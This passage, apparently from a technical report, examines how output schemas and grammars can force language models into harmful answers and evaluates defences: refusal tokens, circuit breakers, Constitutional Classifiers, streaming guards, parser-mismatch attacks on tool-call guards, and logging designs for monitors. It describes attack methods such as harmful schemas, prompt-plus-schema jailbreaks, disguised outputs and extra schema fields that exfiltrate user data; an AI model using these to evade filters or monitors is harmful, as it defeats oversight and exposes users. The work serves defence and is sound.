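A model can also fail to decline when a decoder restricts it to a list of answers, even if the list includes a way to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models that had to choose one of ten software tools, or answer "None" if no tool suited the request. The requests were harmless, so declining was a matter of accuracy, not safety. The prompt always offered "None", and the grammar permitted it.

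Enforcing the list reduced the rate of correct refusals to pick a tool in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free generation. It did not clearly improve the rate in the other two. The same grammar improved the choice of tool when one was needed, so a developer who measured only those cases would miss the drop in correct refusals.

Part of the loss came from cutting the answer short. A grammar both restricts the tokens and decides where the answer ends, and Lee separated these effects by adding a test with one-line answers and no list. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit reduced correct declining by 20.0 points and the list restored 19.5. Across all the tests, the list helped mostly by making answers readable. Of 698 wrong answers that became correct "None" answers, 545 had originally contained no readable answer.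 The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, and larger models may decline more reliably. Operators of small models, at least, should test a decline option with the decoder switched on.

### Circuit breakers: interrupting harmful text

CodeShield and a refusal option both give the model something safe to say. Circuit breakers, a training method from earlier research, instead act on the model's internal activity while it writes. When that activity starts to resemble the patterns that accompany harmful text, the trained model diverts it, so the answer breaks off or becomes useless. In principle this suits forced text well, because a model forced to begin a harmful answer can still be diverted before finishing it.

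The cleanest way for a model to stop is to produce a special end-of-text token, but a decoder enforcing a grammar blocks that token until the form is complete. A diverted model therefore still has to fill the remaining fields, even if only with a few meaningless words.

Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama 3 8B with a version trained with circuit breakers. They used the first 50 requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

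| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt alone | 82% | 6% |
| Openly harmful schema | 84% | 32% |
| Request divided between prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
| Jailbreak prompt and harmful schema together | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers helped against harmful schemas, where a prompt filter had no effect. The third row is weak evidence about them, because the small model often failed to put a divided request together. The worrying result is in the last row, where adding a jailbreak prompt to the schema raised the attack success rate from 32% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt's framing keeps the recognizable harmful pattern from forming, so the circuit breaker is not triggered, and the schema then commits the model to answering.

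Unlike the soup request, the combined attack contains a jailbreak prompt, which a prompt filter might catch. Circuit breakers and a prompt filter could therefore each stop attacks that the other misses, though the study didn't test them together.

With 50 requests, a measured rate of 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 46%. The fall from 84% and the rise to 78% are both too large to be chance. However, results from one eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 can't show how well the method would work on a frontier model.

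The evidence on normal use is weaker than the paper claims. The group also ran both models on 50 ordinary schemas at each of four difficulty levels and counted the valid answers. They report that the two models' rates differ by at most two percentage points, but their table shows 48% for the ordinary model and 54% with circuit breakers on the hardest schemas. The six-point gap favours circuit breakers, but it amounts to three schemas and could easily be chance. A more basic problem is that the decoder enforces the format for both models, and the test didn't check whether the answers in a valid form were correct.

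### A refusal token that no grammar can block

The sender's grammar limits all of these remedies, because the model can output only what the grammar permits. Zhang and colleagues propose that the service reserve a special token meaning "I refuse" and never mask it, even when the grammar excludes it. They describe this in a few lines among other possible defences and did not build or test it.

The change to the decoder would be small. Write $r$ for the refusal token. At each step, the service would replace the set of allowed tokens $A(h)$ with $A(h) \cup \{r\}$. If the model picked $r$, the service would stop and report a refusal. With the usual rescaling, the chance of a refusal at that step would be

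$$q(r \mid h) = \frac{p(r \mid h)}{p(r \mid h) + \alpha(h)},$$

where $\alpha(h)$ is again the total probability that the model gave to tokens the grammar allows.

In the one-soup grammar, $\alpha(h)$ was 0.032. If the model gave the refusal token a probability of 0.01, the chance of a refusal at that point would rise from zero to 0.01 / 0.042, or about 24%. But this would also affect honest developers. If a form required a product code whose first token had a probability of only 0.01%, and the refusal token had the same probability, the service would refuse half of these harmless requests.

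It would be safer to read the refusal token's probability before any masking or rescaling and stop the answer only if it passed a threshold. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) tried this on models without grammars in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. They trained three small open models to produce a special token whenever they were writing something harmful or about to. One part of the training raised the token's probability in harmful answers, and two others kept the rest of the text nearly unchanged, both after the token and in harmless conversations. The service flags an answer when the probability passes 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model, even if the token never appears.

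This design fits forced text particularly well. In one test by Xhonneux and colleagues, the sender wrote the opening of the model's answer, and the service could still read the token's probability at each word of that opening. A schema that forces text puts the model in a similar position. They did not test schemas, though, and the method depends on the provider seeing the probabilities and withholding flagged text. Anyone running the model on their own computer can ignore the flag, just as they could remove a reserved refusal token from their own decoder.

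An older method puts the decision at the start of the answer. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin each answer with one token meaning "refuse" or another meaning "respond", which lets an operator make the model stricter by adjusting the threshold for refusing. The model learns to follow the token with a matching answer, but this isn't guaranteed. The token would also come before any text the schema forces, so the model could object only to what it had already read in the request. If the provider doesn't show it the schema, it might have read only a harmless instruction such as "Fill in the form."

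Constraints can also enforce a refusal instead of blocking one. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a guard model checks the request first, and the decoder can force the opening of a refusal whenever the guard finds harm. The paper proves that a system with this rule behaves exactly like one where the guard blocks the request. Forced refusals are therefore only as accurate as the guard, and existing guards missed most divided requests.

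Current decoding software already has many of the features needed to keep refusal possible. XGrammar, the decoder in the circuit-breaker test, lets a developer combine free text, schemas and individual special tokens in one grammar, according to MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the announcement of its latest major version. A service could probably use this to wrap every customer's schema in a larger grammar that allows either the schema or a refusal. But the refusal option exists only if the grammar's author adds it, and the announcement mentions no refusal token that stays available whatever the grammar. Zhang and colleagues reported the weakness to XGrammar's maintainers, who acknowledged it.

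| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Refusal reported outside the schema | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Refusal branch written into the grammar | Possible now, if the sender wants one |
| Token that marks a refusal or harmful text | Tested in research, without user grammars |
| Refusal token that no user grammar can block | Proposed only |

The first row achieves much of what the last row is meant to achieve, but neither company explains how its service produces a refusal when a schema applies. The decoder may still allow a token for refusing, or a separate classifier may stop the answer. GPT-5 tends to write `pass`, which suggests that the model itself does not always have, or does not always use, a way to refuse under a programming grammar.

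### The cost to software that expects valid output

Any refusal that overrides the schema breaks the guarantee of a valid answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a response is guaranteed to match the schema only if it contains no refusal and wasn't cut short. A program therefore has to check for both before it reads the data, or the failure may appear somewhere else. In Anthropic's PHP library, for instance, an answer that can't be read as the expected form may come back as an empty value, which a program that doesn't check for it could store as a missing customer name. Anthropic also charges for the tokens generated in a refusal.

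For an honest app, false refusals are the bigger problem. If a service wrongly refused one request in a thousand, a company that processes a million invoices a month would have 1,000 to handle some other way. The company could send them to a person or another model, but someone would have to build and maintain that process.

Decoders would need changes too, since an unexpected special token can stop them from working. In *tool_choice*, a bug report about the model GLM-5.2, a user described crashes and requests that hung until they timed out. The user suspected a special token that the grammar didn't account for, and asked whether the decoder could tolerate such tokens. A reserved refusal token would have to work with every model, grammar and decoder that a service supports, or it could cause the same failures.

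Honest developers can avoid most of these problems by including a refusal option in the schema. A reply in another OpenAI forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, recommends giving the model two permitted forms, one for the data and one for a refusal or an error. Both kinds of answer are then valid, and the program can tell them apart. This protects an app from its users, who control the message but not the schema. It does not help when the sender also writes the schema, because they will leave out the refusal form.

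## Experiments on checking generated text and tool calls

An output filter reads the answer, so it doesn't need to find the harmful part of the request. If a schema gets the cooking assistant to write out the Midnight Soup recipe, the recipe will be in the answer even if the prompt was harmless. The same is true of a divided request, because the answer still has to contain what the sender wanted.

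The filter also receives forced text, because the decoder appends forced tokens to the answer just as it appends tokens the model chose. The finished text does not show which tokens were forced.

A filter that reads the answer would solve most of the problem if it could reliably recognize harmful text and stop it in time without blocking honest users. Researchers have tested such filters on ordinary text far more thoroughly than they have tested schema filters.

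### Finished answers and streamed answers

The simplest output filter checks the answer once, after the model has finished. It has the full context, but the service must either keep the user waiting or send unchecked text. A streaming filter checks the answer as the model writes it and stops it if it detects a problem.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) distinguishes a streaming filter's job of deciding whether text breaks the rules from its job of holding that text back before release. A filter that recognizes the soup recipe just after the service has sent the last ingredient has identified the violation but failed to hold it back.

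The filter's designer also has to choose how often to check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgment, while a check on the finished answer comes too late. Their guard checks each sentence as it is completed. The service holds that sentence back during the check while the model writes the next one, so the user sees the text about one sentence behind the model.

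As with long conversations, frequent checks are expensive if the guard rereads everything each time, but a streaming guard can save its earlier work.

Sentence checks may also work poorly on JSON. The guard from Yu and colleagues uses punctuation to find sentence boundaries, and if there are none, it checks only at the end. A form full of short values might not contain a full stop. For structured answers, a natural alternative would be to check each field as the model completes it.

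### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic ran the best-known tests of output filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a Claude model with one classifier for the input and another for the output. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The classifiers they tested covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

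After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and successive estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer stops at the second token, even though the third estimate is lower. Because a service can't undo a stop, the training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

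Anthropic then paid people to break the system, a practice called red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, mentions one universal jailbreak of this first system from the bounty program.

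That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Red-teamers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate.

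In a smaller comparison on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Most of the improvement came from the input classifier. If a harmful schema never reached it, that protection would be lost, and the output classifier would have to stop the request.

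The red-teaming also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that a programming error had let the service send up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag, which could be enough for a short recipe.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in a system that reads the input and output separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

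*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's response, an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer as it is generated, in the context of the request. Disguised answers become easier to recognize because the classifier's input includes the instruction to disguise them. Requests scattered in pieces often become detectable too, once the model starts to reassemble the pieces in its answer.

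The exchange classifier worked better than the two separate classifiers but used 50% more compute. Anthropic reduced the compute by screening every exchange with a lighter method and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final system, the first screen is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity at each token. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model with 4 billion parameters.

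If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe scores a suspicious exchange at 2 and the second classifier scores it at −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

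The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Costs are relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | Cost | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
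| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell. According to Anthropic, the final system's total is roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. The rounds are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between them.

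Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the program spent about 1,700 hours attacking the fourth system and found no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than before, based on the 0.38% measured in 2025. Compared with Anthropic's later version of separate classifiers, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both rates are low enough for a commercial service.

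### Whether these tests covered output constraints

Neither of Anthropic's papers lists schemas or grammars among the conditions tested. Sharma and colleagues note that they tested a chatbot with preset questions and that robustness in other settings remains an open question. They ran their tests months before Anthropic introduced its schema feature in beta. The red-teamers in the later study had API access, but the study doesn't report whether they could send a schema or whether anyone tried.

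The scattered requests are the closest to a request divided between a prompt and a schema, because in both cases no single piece looks harmful and the model has to combine them. The exchange classifier's success against scattered requests is therefore encouraging, especially since the pieces tend to come together in the answer. However, that classifier received the whole input. One that receives the messages and the answer but not the schema would lack part of the context.

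The probe might also miss a harmful value in a form if the value is only a few tokens long. During training, Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't stop an answer, and the live system uses a similar running average. The harmless field names and punctuation around a short value could keep that average too low to stop the answer. Nobody has published a test of this, but it would be easy to run one on forms with values of different lengths.

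An output filter has one clear benefit even if attackers know about it. They have to disguise the answer, which makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise method and 49% with another. In the schema tests, the harmful answers to divided requests got nearly perfect quality scores, but they didn't have to get past an output filter.

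### An open guard that reads text as it streams

Anthropic's classifiers aren't available to other companies, but some streaming guards are. Alibaba's Qwen team released one under a license that permits commercial use. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages. The streaming version labels the answer safe, controversial or unsafe after each token.

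To avoid accidental stops, the guard raises a flag only if two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. If a guard misjudged one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others, a harmless 500-token answer would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, but only about a 0.05% chance of containing two in a row. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual benefit is smaller.

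The Qwen team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. The 8-billion-parameter streaming guard averaged 81.1 on English answers, against 83.9 for a version that reads finished answers. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming guard raised its flag in that sentence about 86% of the time.

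Other guards' scores can drop more when they judge partial text. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that the score of Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to read complete text, fell from 92 to 85 on one test set. It also reports that a detector using the protected model's internal activity could be competitive with separate guard models, which supports Anthropic's choice of a probe.

Yu and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard with SentGuard, which has 4 billion parameters. The table shows the results on the four test sets that other groups built. A false positive here is a safe answer that the guard flagged at any point.

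| Test set | Qwen: caught within two sentences | Qwen: false positives | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 15.3% | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 3.8% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 4.0% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

SentGuard did better at early detection on all four sets, though its creators ran the comparison. The false positive rates matter more for an operator. Even a 4% rate would wrongly stop 40,000 answers per million, while Anthropic's final system refused at most 500 per million. These rates aren't entirely comparable, because the test sets contain many borderline answers and the open guards cover far more subjects than weapons. They do show that Anthropic's low refusal rate won't necessarily carry over to a filter for every kind of harm.

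The guards also differ in whether they detect harmful text once it appears or try to predict it. The Qwen team labeled its training data by having models continue each partial answer. A token counted as the start of unsafe text only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe without any continuation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, and reports more timely stops than with a comparable guard that only detects harmful text once it appears.

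A predictive guard could help with forced text by stopping the answer before the first ingredient, once the form contains "Midnight Soup" and the name of an ingredients field. It would still have to let through the menu software's harmless forms, which contain the same name.

### Which objections to output filters still hold

Zhang and colleagues write that major APIs such as OpenAI's and Google's often omit output filters because of delay, cost and false positives. However, OpenAI's documentation describes a content filter that can stop an answer partway through.

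Anthropic has largely answered the objection about cost, at least for model providers. A company that uses someone else's model through an API can't run a probe, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activity. The company would have to pay for a separate guard, and the added cost could be closer to the 23.7% of Anthropic's first system.

Delay is a smaller problem than it was, because current guards check text while the model is still writing it. It matters even less for structured output, because the receiving program usually can't use the output until the closing brace arrives. A filter can therefore check the complete output and add only its own running time. A chatbot user who watches the words appear would notice much more if a filter held the text back until it was complete.

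The rate of false positives depends on the subject a filter covers. Anthropic's results show that false positives can be rare when a provider trains a filter for a narrow and very dangerous field. They remain a problem for the open guards, which cover everything from insults to copyright. A restaurant group with one secret recipe would have an easier task, since it knows exactly what text to block.

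The remaining and more fundamental objection is that an attack and a legitimate safety evaluation can produce the same text, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the restaurant group hires testers to find out whether the assistant leaks the recipe, a successful test produces the same completed form as a real theft. A filter that reads only answers must block both or pass both.

An exchange classifier helps distinguish a thief from a tester if their requests differ, but a thief can copy the tester's request as well, and no classifier can separate identical exchanges. The provider needs information from outside the exchange, such as a list of accounts it has approved for testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of each token, which would show whether the sender or the model supplied a harmful phrase, but the record would be the same for a thief and a tester who send the same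 schema.

How much this objection matters depends on what the filter protects. If the text itself is dangerous, like instructions for a chemical weapon, a provider can reasonably block it for everyone except approved testers. The recipe is similar, because the group wants it kept secret whatever the reader intends. The objection is stronger for material such as examples of fraud or abuse, which moderators and researchers need to handle every day and which a provider can't simply withhold from unknown customers.

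### When the output is an action

Tool calls are also generated text. The model writes a tool's name and inputs as JSON. A program or person, here called the guard, approves or rejects each call, and another program, the executor, carries out the approved ones.

The check is useful only if the guard and the executor parse the call the same way. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, study attacks in which the two parse the same text differently, so the guard approves one action and the executor carries out another. The log normally records the call as the guard parsed it, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

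JSON's rules leave some choices to each program, and programs sometimes disagree even without an attacker. For instance, one program may fill in a missing quantity with a default value while another leaves it out. Of 55 pairs of widely used parsers, 43 interpreted at least one specially written input differently. Among 4,693 published tool schemas, 558 led to different inputs or verdicts depending on the software.

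These attacks usually require more than a cleverly worded prompt. None of the ten models the researchers tested wrote the malformed structure into a call itself, although most copied it into text fields that another program might parse later. The main danger comes from someone who can alter a call on its way to the executor or controls a tool's schema.

The study compared several defences against an attacker who knows how each one works. The table gives the results of nine tests with fixed inputs.

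| Defence | What the guard and executor do | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The guard checks the call against the schema, then the executor parses the original text | 9 of 9 |
| One parse at the guard | The guard parses and checks the call but forwards the original text | 9 of 9 |
| Two parsers compared | The guard rejects a call if its two parsers disagree | 1 or 3 of 9, depending on the parsers |
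| Shared parse | The guard and the executor use the same parsed call, with approved fields only | 0 of 9 |

Schema validation stopped none of the malicious calls because they fit the schema. Parsing the calls carefully in the guard also failed, because the executor then interpreted the original text separately. Comparing two parsers worked only when they happened to differ on the point the attacker was exploiting.

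The shared parse removes the second interpretation. It works as follows:

1. One program parses the call, including any JSON inside text fields that the operator has marked as containing it.
2. The program keeps only the fields in a schema that the operator has approved and fills in missing default values.
3. The guard checks the resulting call.
4. The executor runs that same call. If it has to travel over a network, the guard writes it in a standard form and adds a cryptographic seal, which the executor checks first.

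Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also tried 7,412 automatically generated inputs. For one guard-executor pair, 361 triggered the attacker's action with no defence and 352 did so with schema validation. None did with the shared parse, which the researchers tested on six such pairs. Some attacks succeeded again when the researchers left out any one of the field restriction, the parsing of embedded JSON and the seal.

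The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls, a better result than most text classifiers achieve. It does better because it only has to ensure that the guard and the executor receive the same call, without judging meaning.

Limiting calls to approved fields also helped against a dishonest tool server. When the server added a field to a familiar tool's schema, models usually filled it with the user's private data, and the guard's log omitted the field. The shared parse removed the extra field from all 190 calls the researchers tested.

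Constrained decoding by the provider doesn't replace this defence. OpenAI's strict mode made every call complete, which ended disagreements over missing fields. But it controls only what the model generates, so it can't prevent later changes to the call or make a deceptive schema safe.

The version of the defence in the study doesn't check data types or handle schemas that offer alternative forms. It also relies on operators to mark text fields that contain JSON, and none of the surveyed schemas had these marks. If the guard's own rules permit a harmful action, the shared parse will pass it on unchanged.

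Output filters for structured answers can have the same mismatch. JSON allows more than one way to write the same character, so a filter that searches the raw text for a forbidden word can miss one that appears once the customer's software parses the answer. In one of the study's tests, such a filter let through a file name it should have blocked, but the same check caught the name after parsing. A filter for JSON answers should therefore read the parsed values.

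### Why valid structure isn't evidence of safe content

A schema can require a text field called "method", but any text is valid there, including the secret recipe. Valid output for a schema with one free text field can therefore contain almost any harmful text.

Under constrained decoding, validity tells a monitor even less. The effect of a successful validity check on the odds that an answer is harmful is

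$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{valid})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{valid})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

The decoder makes every finished answer valid, whether harmful or not, so both probabilities in the last fraction are 1 and the odds don't change.

A harmful answer can even pass a validity check that a refusal fails. The completed form with the Midnight Soup recipe matches its schema, while a refusal in an ordinary sentence doesn't. A developer who counts invalid answers as failures would therefore record the refusal as an error and the recipe as a success. When the sender wrote the schema, a valid answer shows only that the output has the format the sender asked for.

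A schema provides protection if the operator writes it and permits only a short list of safe values, such as the dishes on the public menu. But few useful tools can work with such a short list. A booking tool has to accept any booking number, and another customer's number looks like the user's own. Only a guard that looks up who owns the booking can detect that a schema-valid request to cancel it is harmful.

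## What a monitor of schemas and generated structure would need

No single check in the earlier experiments caught everything, so a provider would need several. It could log the whole request, then check each new schema, mark forced text, check the finished answer, and compare requests from the same account.

Zhang and colleagues propose checking schemas and tracking where each token came from, but they tested only schema checking. The rest of the design is an inference from the results above, and none of those studies tested the stages together. The traffic figures in the examples are hypothetical.

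### A complete log record

For each request, the log should contain:

- every message, including the system prompt
- the output constraint as the service received it
- the tool definitions
- the decoding settings, with the versions of the model and the grammar engine
- the raw answer, before any program parses or tidies it
- whether the model or a filter refused
- the account that sent the request

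For the soup request, a log that omits the constraint differs from a complete one in a single row.

| Field | Log without the constraint | Complete log |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer 417 | Developer 417 |
| System prompt | Cooking assistant, version 12 | Cooking assistant, version 12 |
| Message | "Fill in the form." | "Fill in the form." |
| Output constraint | "json" | Schema 7c1e: dish fixed as "Midnight Soup", free text for ingredients and method |
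| Tool definitions | None | None |
| Decoding settings | Medium randomness, 500-token limit | Medium randomness, 500-token limit |
| Raw answer | A form containing the secret recipe | A form containing the secret recipe |
| Refusal | None | None |

An engineer with the shorter log might spend days sending the model "Fill in the form." without getting a recipe. With the complete log, the engineer would look up what else developer 417 had sent and who else had used schema 7c1e.

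"7c1e" stands for a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Identical schemas have the same hash, and changing one letter produces a different one. The log can therefore contain the hash while the schema is stored separately. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day that use 20,000 different schemas of 5 kilobytes each. Copying the schema into every record would take 50 gigabytes a day. Storing each schema once takes 0.1 gigabytes, and a 32-byte hash in every record adds 0.32 gigabytes a day. The provider has to keep each schema for as long as any record refers to it, because the schema can't be recovered from its hash.

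The log has to include the raw answer because replaying a request may not reproduce it, even with randomness turned off. In *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, Zhang and Arora (2026) tested a feature that speeds up the generation of text forced by a grammar. The grammar fixes this text but not how the engine splits it into tokens. The feature split it differently, which changed what the models generated later in the answer. Only 50% to 74% of the values in free text fields stayed the same, depending on the setup.

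Common logging tools don't produce a complete record by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to AI models, leaves out messages and answers unless the developer opts in, because they are large and often sensitive. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default because of their size. It has a field for the output type, such as "json", but none for the schema. With default settings, the log of the soup request would contain little more than the model's name, "json", some token counts and the reason the answer ended. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a separate repository, where they may have changed.

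Some tools can record schemas. nirga (2025), a developer on the open-source logging library OpenLLMetry, submitted a change that adds the schema to records of calls to Claude and Gemini. With PromptLayer, developers have to put the schema into the log call themselves (*Structured Outputs*). That works for a careful developer, but a log kept to catch misuse shouldn't depend on the sender to include the schema.

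### Checking each schema once

Apps reuse their schemas, so a provider can check a schema once and store the verdict. In the example, each schema appears in 500 requests a day on average, so 20,000 checks cover all 10 million requests. If a check takes two seconds of processor time, checking each schema once takes about 11 hours, while checking every request would take about 5,600. On later days, the provider only has to check new schemas.

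The provider could spend some of the saving on a stronger guard model. Small filters miss connections that the protected model can make, but a provider that runs only 20,000 checks a day could afford to run them on its best model.

A service could run the check while it compiles the schema into a grammar. The first request with a new schema has to wait for compilation anyway, so the check might add little delay. But the check can't share the grammar cache, because Anthropic keeps using a cached grammar when only a "name" or "description" changes. Suppose the menu software's form has a free text field for notes, with the description "Anything the waiter should know". If someone changed the description to "The full recipe", the service wouldn't recompile the schema, and a check tied to compilation wouldn't run. The monitor therefore needs its own hash of the complete schema, including descriptions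 and field order.

Field names, descriptions and listed values are easy to extract, but patterns are harder because they can describe a phrase without literally containing it. A program can generate a few strings that match each pattern and add them to the extracted text. The guard should then read all of this text in its place in the form and determine what a completed form would contain. That would be a recipe for Midnight Soup for the soup request, and a price and a list of allergens for the menu software.

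Zhang and colleagues also suggest a test that needs less computation, which flags schemas with a suspicious amount of fixed text relative to their rules. It would not distinguish the two soup forms, which have the same fixed value and the same number of fields. The schema for a moderation app with a long list of abuse categories would look more suspicious than either form.

A joint filter can't reuse its verdicts in this way, because they also depend on the prompt. The home-cooking app's form is harmless with the app's own message but harmful with the waiters' question about the New Year's Eve dish, so reusing the first verdict would let the second request through. Storing a verdict for each pair of prompt and schema wouldn't save many checks either, since most messages are new.

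Schema verdicts can still reduce the joint filter's work. Some schemas, such as a form that permits only "in stock" or "sold out", are safe with almost any prompt, and the provider can block others outright. If 70% of requests used schemas from these two groups, the joint filter would read 3 million requests a day instead of 10 million.

Rereading a long conversation only when a new schema appears, as suggested earlier, would fit Anthropic's service. The service already has to handle a change of output format when it happens, because the change invalidates the prompt cache, which stores work on the earlier part of the conversation.

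Apps that build a new schema for every request would reduce the saving. A clinic's software, for example, might list the patients in today's waiting room as the permitted values. If 1% of requests had their own schema, the provider would need 100,000 extra checks a day, five times the original number. It could reduce this work by recognizing a familiar schema in which only the list has changed and checking only the new values, which could still include a harmful phrase.

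### Marking forced text

When the mask permits only one token, the monitor can record that token as the sender's text and not the model's. Zhang and Arora built something similar to save time. A small, fast program guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together. The grammar supplies some of the guesses, and a label on each token shows whether it came from the grammar or a model. Working out these guesses took 1.0% to 1.3% of the time for each step.

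Counting the steps where the mask permits only one token would miss some forced text. If the next word has to be "dish", the mask might permit the tokens "d", "di" and "dish", because each begins that word. The model can then choose among three tokens, but all of them lead to the same text. Checking whether the grammar permits only one next character is more accurate. XGrammar, the grammar engine that Zhang and Arora used, can already return the longest string that the grammar forces from a given point.

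The table counts characters in the answers to the two forms, assuming the grammar allows no optional spaces. The secret recipe is 600 characters long, and the menu software's answer gives the price as "8.50" and the allergens as "milk, celery". The model's share includes the quotation marks that end its text, because the model determines where that text ends.

| | Secret recipe | Menu entry |
|---|---|---|
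| Forced field names and punctuation | 38 | 35 |
| Forced dish name | 13 | 13 |
| Text from the model | 600 | 18 |
| Forced share | 8% | 73% |

The harmless answer has by far the larger share of forced text, so that share is not a useful measure of harm. Ordinary forms contain plenty of forced text. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) ran six extraction tasks, such as filling in a contact card, and the engine wrote 31% of the tokens without sampling them from the model.

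The position of the forced text is more useful to a reviewer. In the soup answer, the marks show that the sender supplied "Midnight Soup" and the model supplied the recipe. The reviewer can then look into why the sender asked for that dish and why the model didn't refuse. The marks can't show whether the sender was a thief or a tester. They also don't show that the forced name led to the recipe, since the recipe counts as the model's text.

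A monitor also needs to handle text that is only partly forced. If a list of soups permits only "tomato" and "leek", the model chooses the soup with its first letter and the grammar supplies the rest. A simple log would then mark "omato" as the sender's text, although the model chose the soup. A better log would record how many options the model had at each choice. *GRID* (2026) describes a system for generating database queries that does something similar. The system records every token, including those inside forced text, and how many tokens the grammar blocked at that step.

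Each GRID record also contains a hash of the previous record, so if a record is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. This could help detect tampering where customers keep the logs themselves. A dishonest customer could still change a record and recalculate every later hash, so the provider would have to keep its own copy of the latest hash.

An operator whose engine doesn't label tokens can recover the labels later without using the model. A program can run the stored schema over the stored answer and find each point where only one character was possible. Like any search for forced text, it should ignore case.

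Recovering the marks later may be more reliable than saving the engine's labels, because Zhang and Arora's system skips labeling for some requests, including those that ask for the model's token probabilities. The system also doesn't calculate the model's probabilities for forced tokens, so a monitor couldn't use them to see whether the model was close to refusing or flagging the text. The network still processes those tokens, so a probe could read its internal activity.

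### Checking the answer with its field names

The output filter should receive the answer after a program has parsed the JSON, with each value next to its field name and the mark showing who supplied it:

- dish (fixed by the sender): Midnight Soup
- ingredients (written by the model): leeks, cream and so on
- method (written by the model): the cooking steps

Field names matter most when the values are short. If a form has true-or-false fields for leeks, cream and nutmeg, the model might generate only "true, true, false", and a filter would need the field names to recognize that as a list of ingredients.

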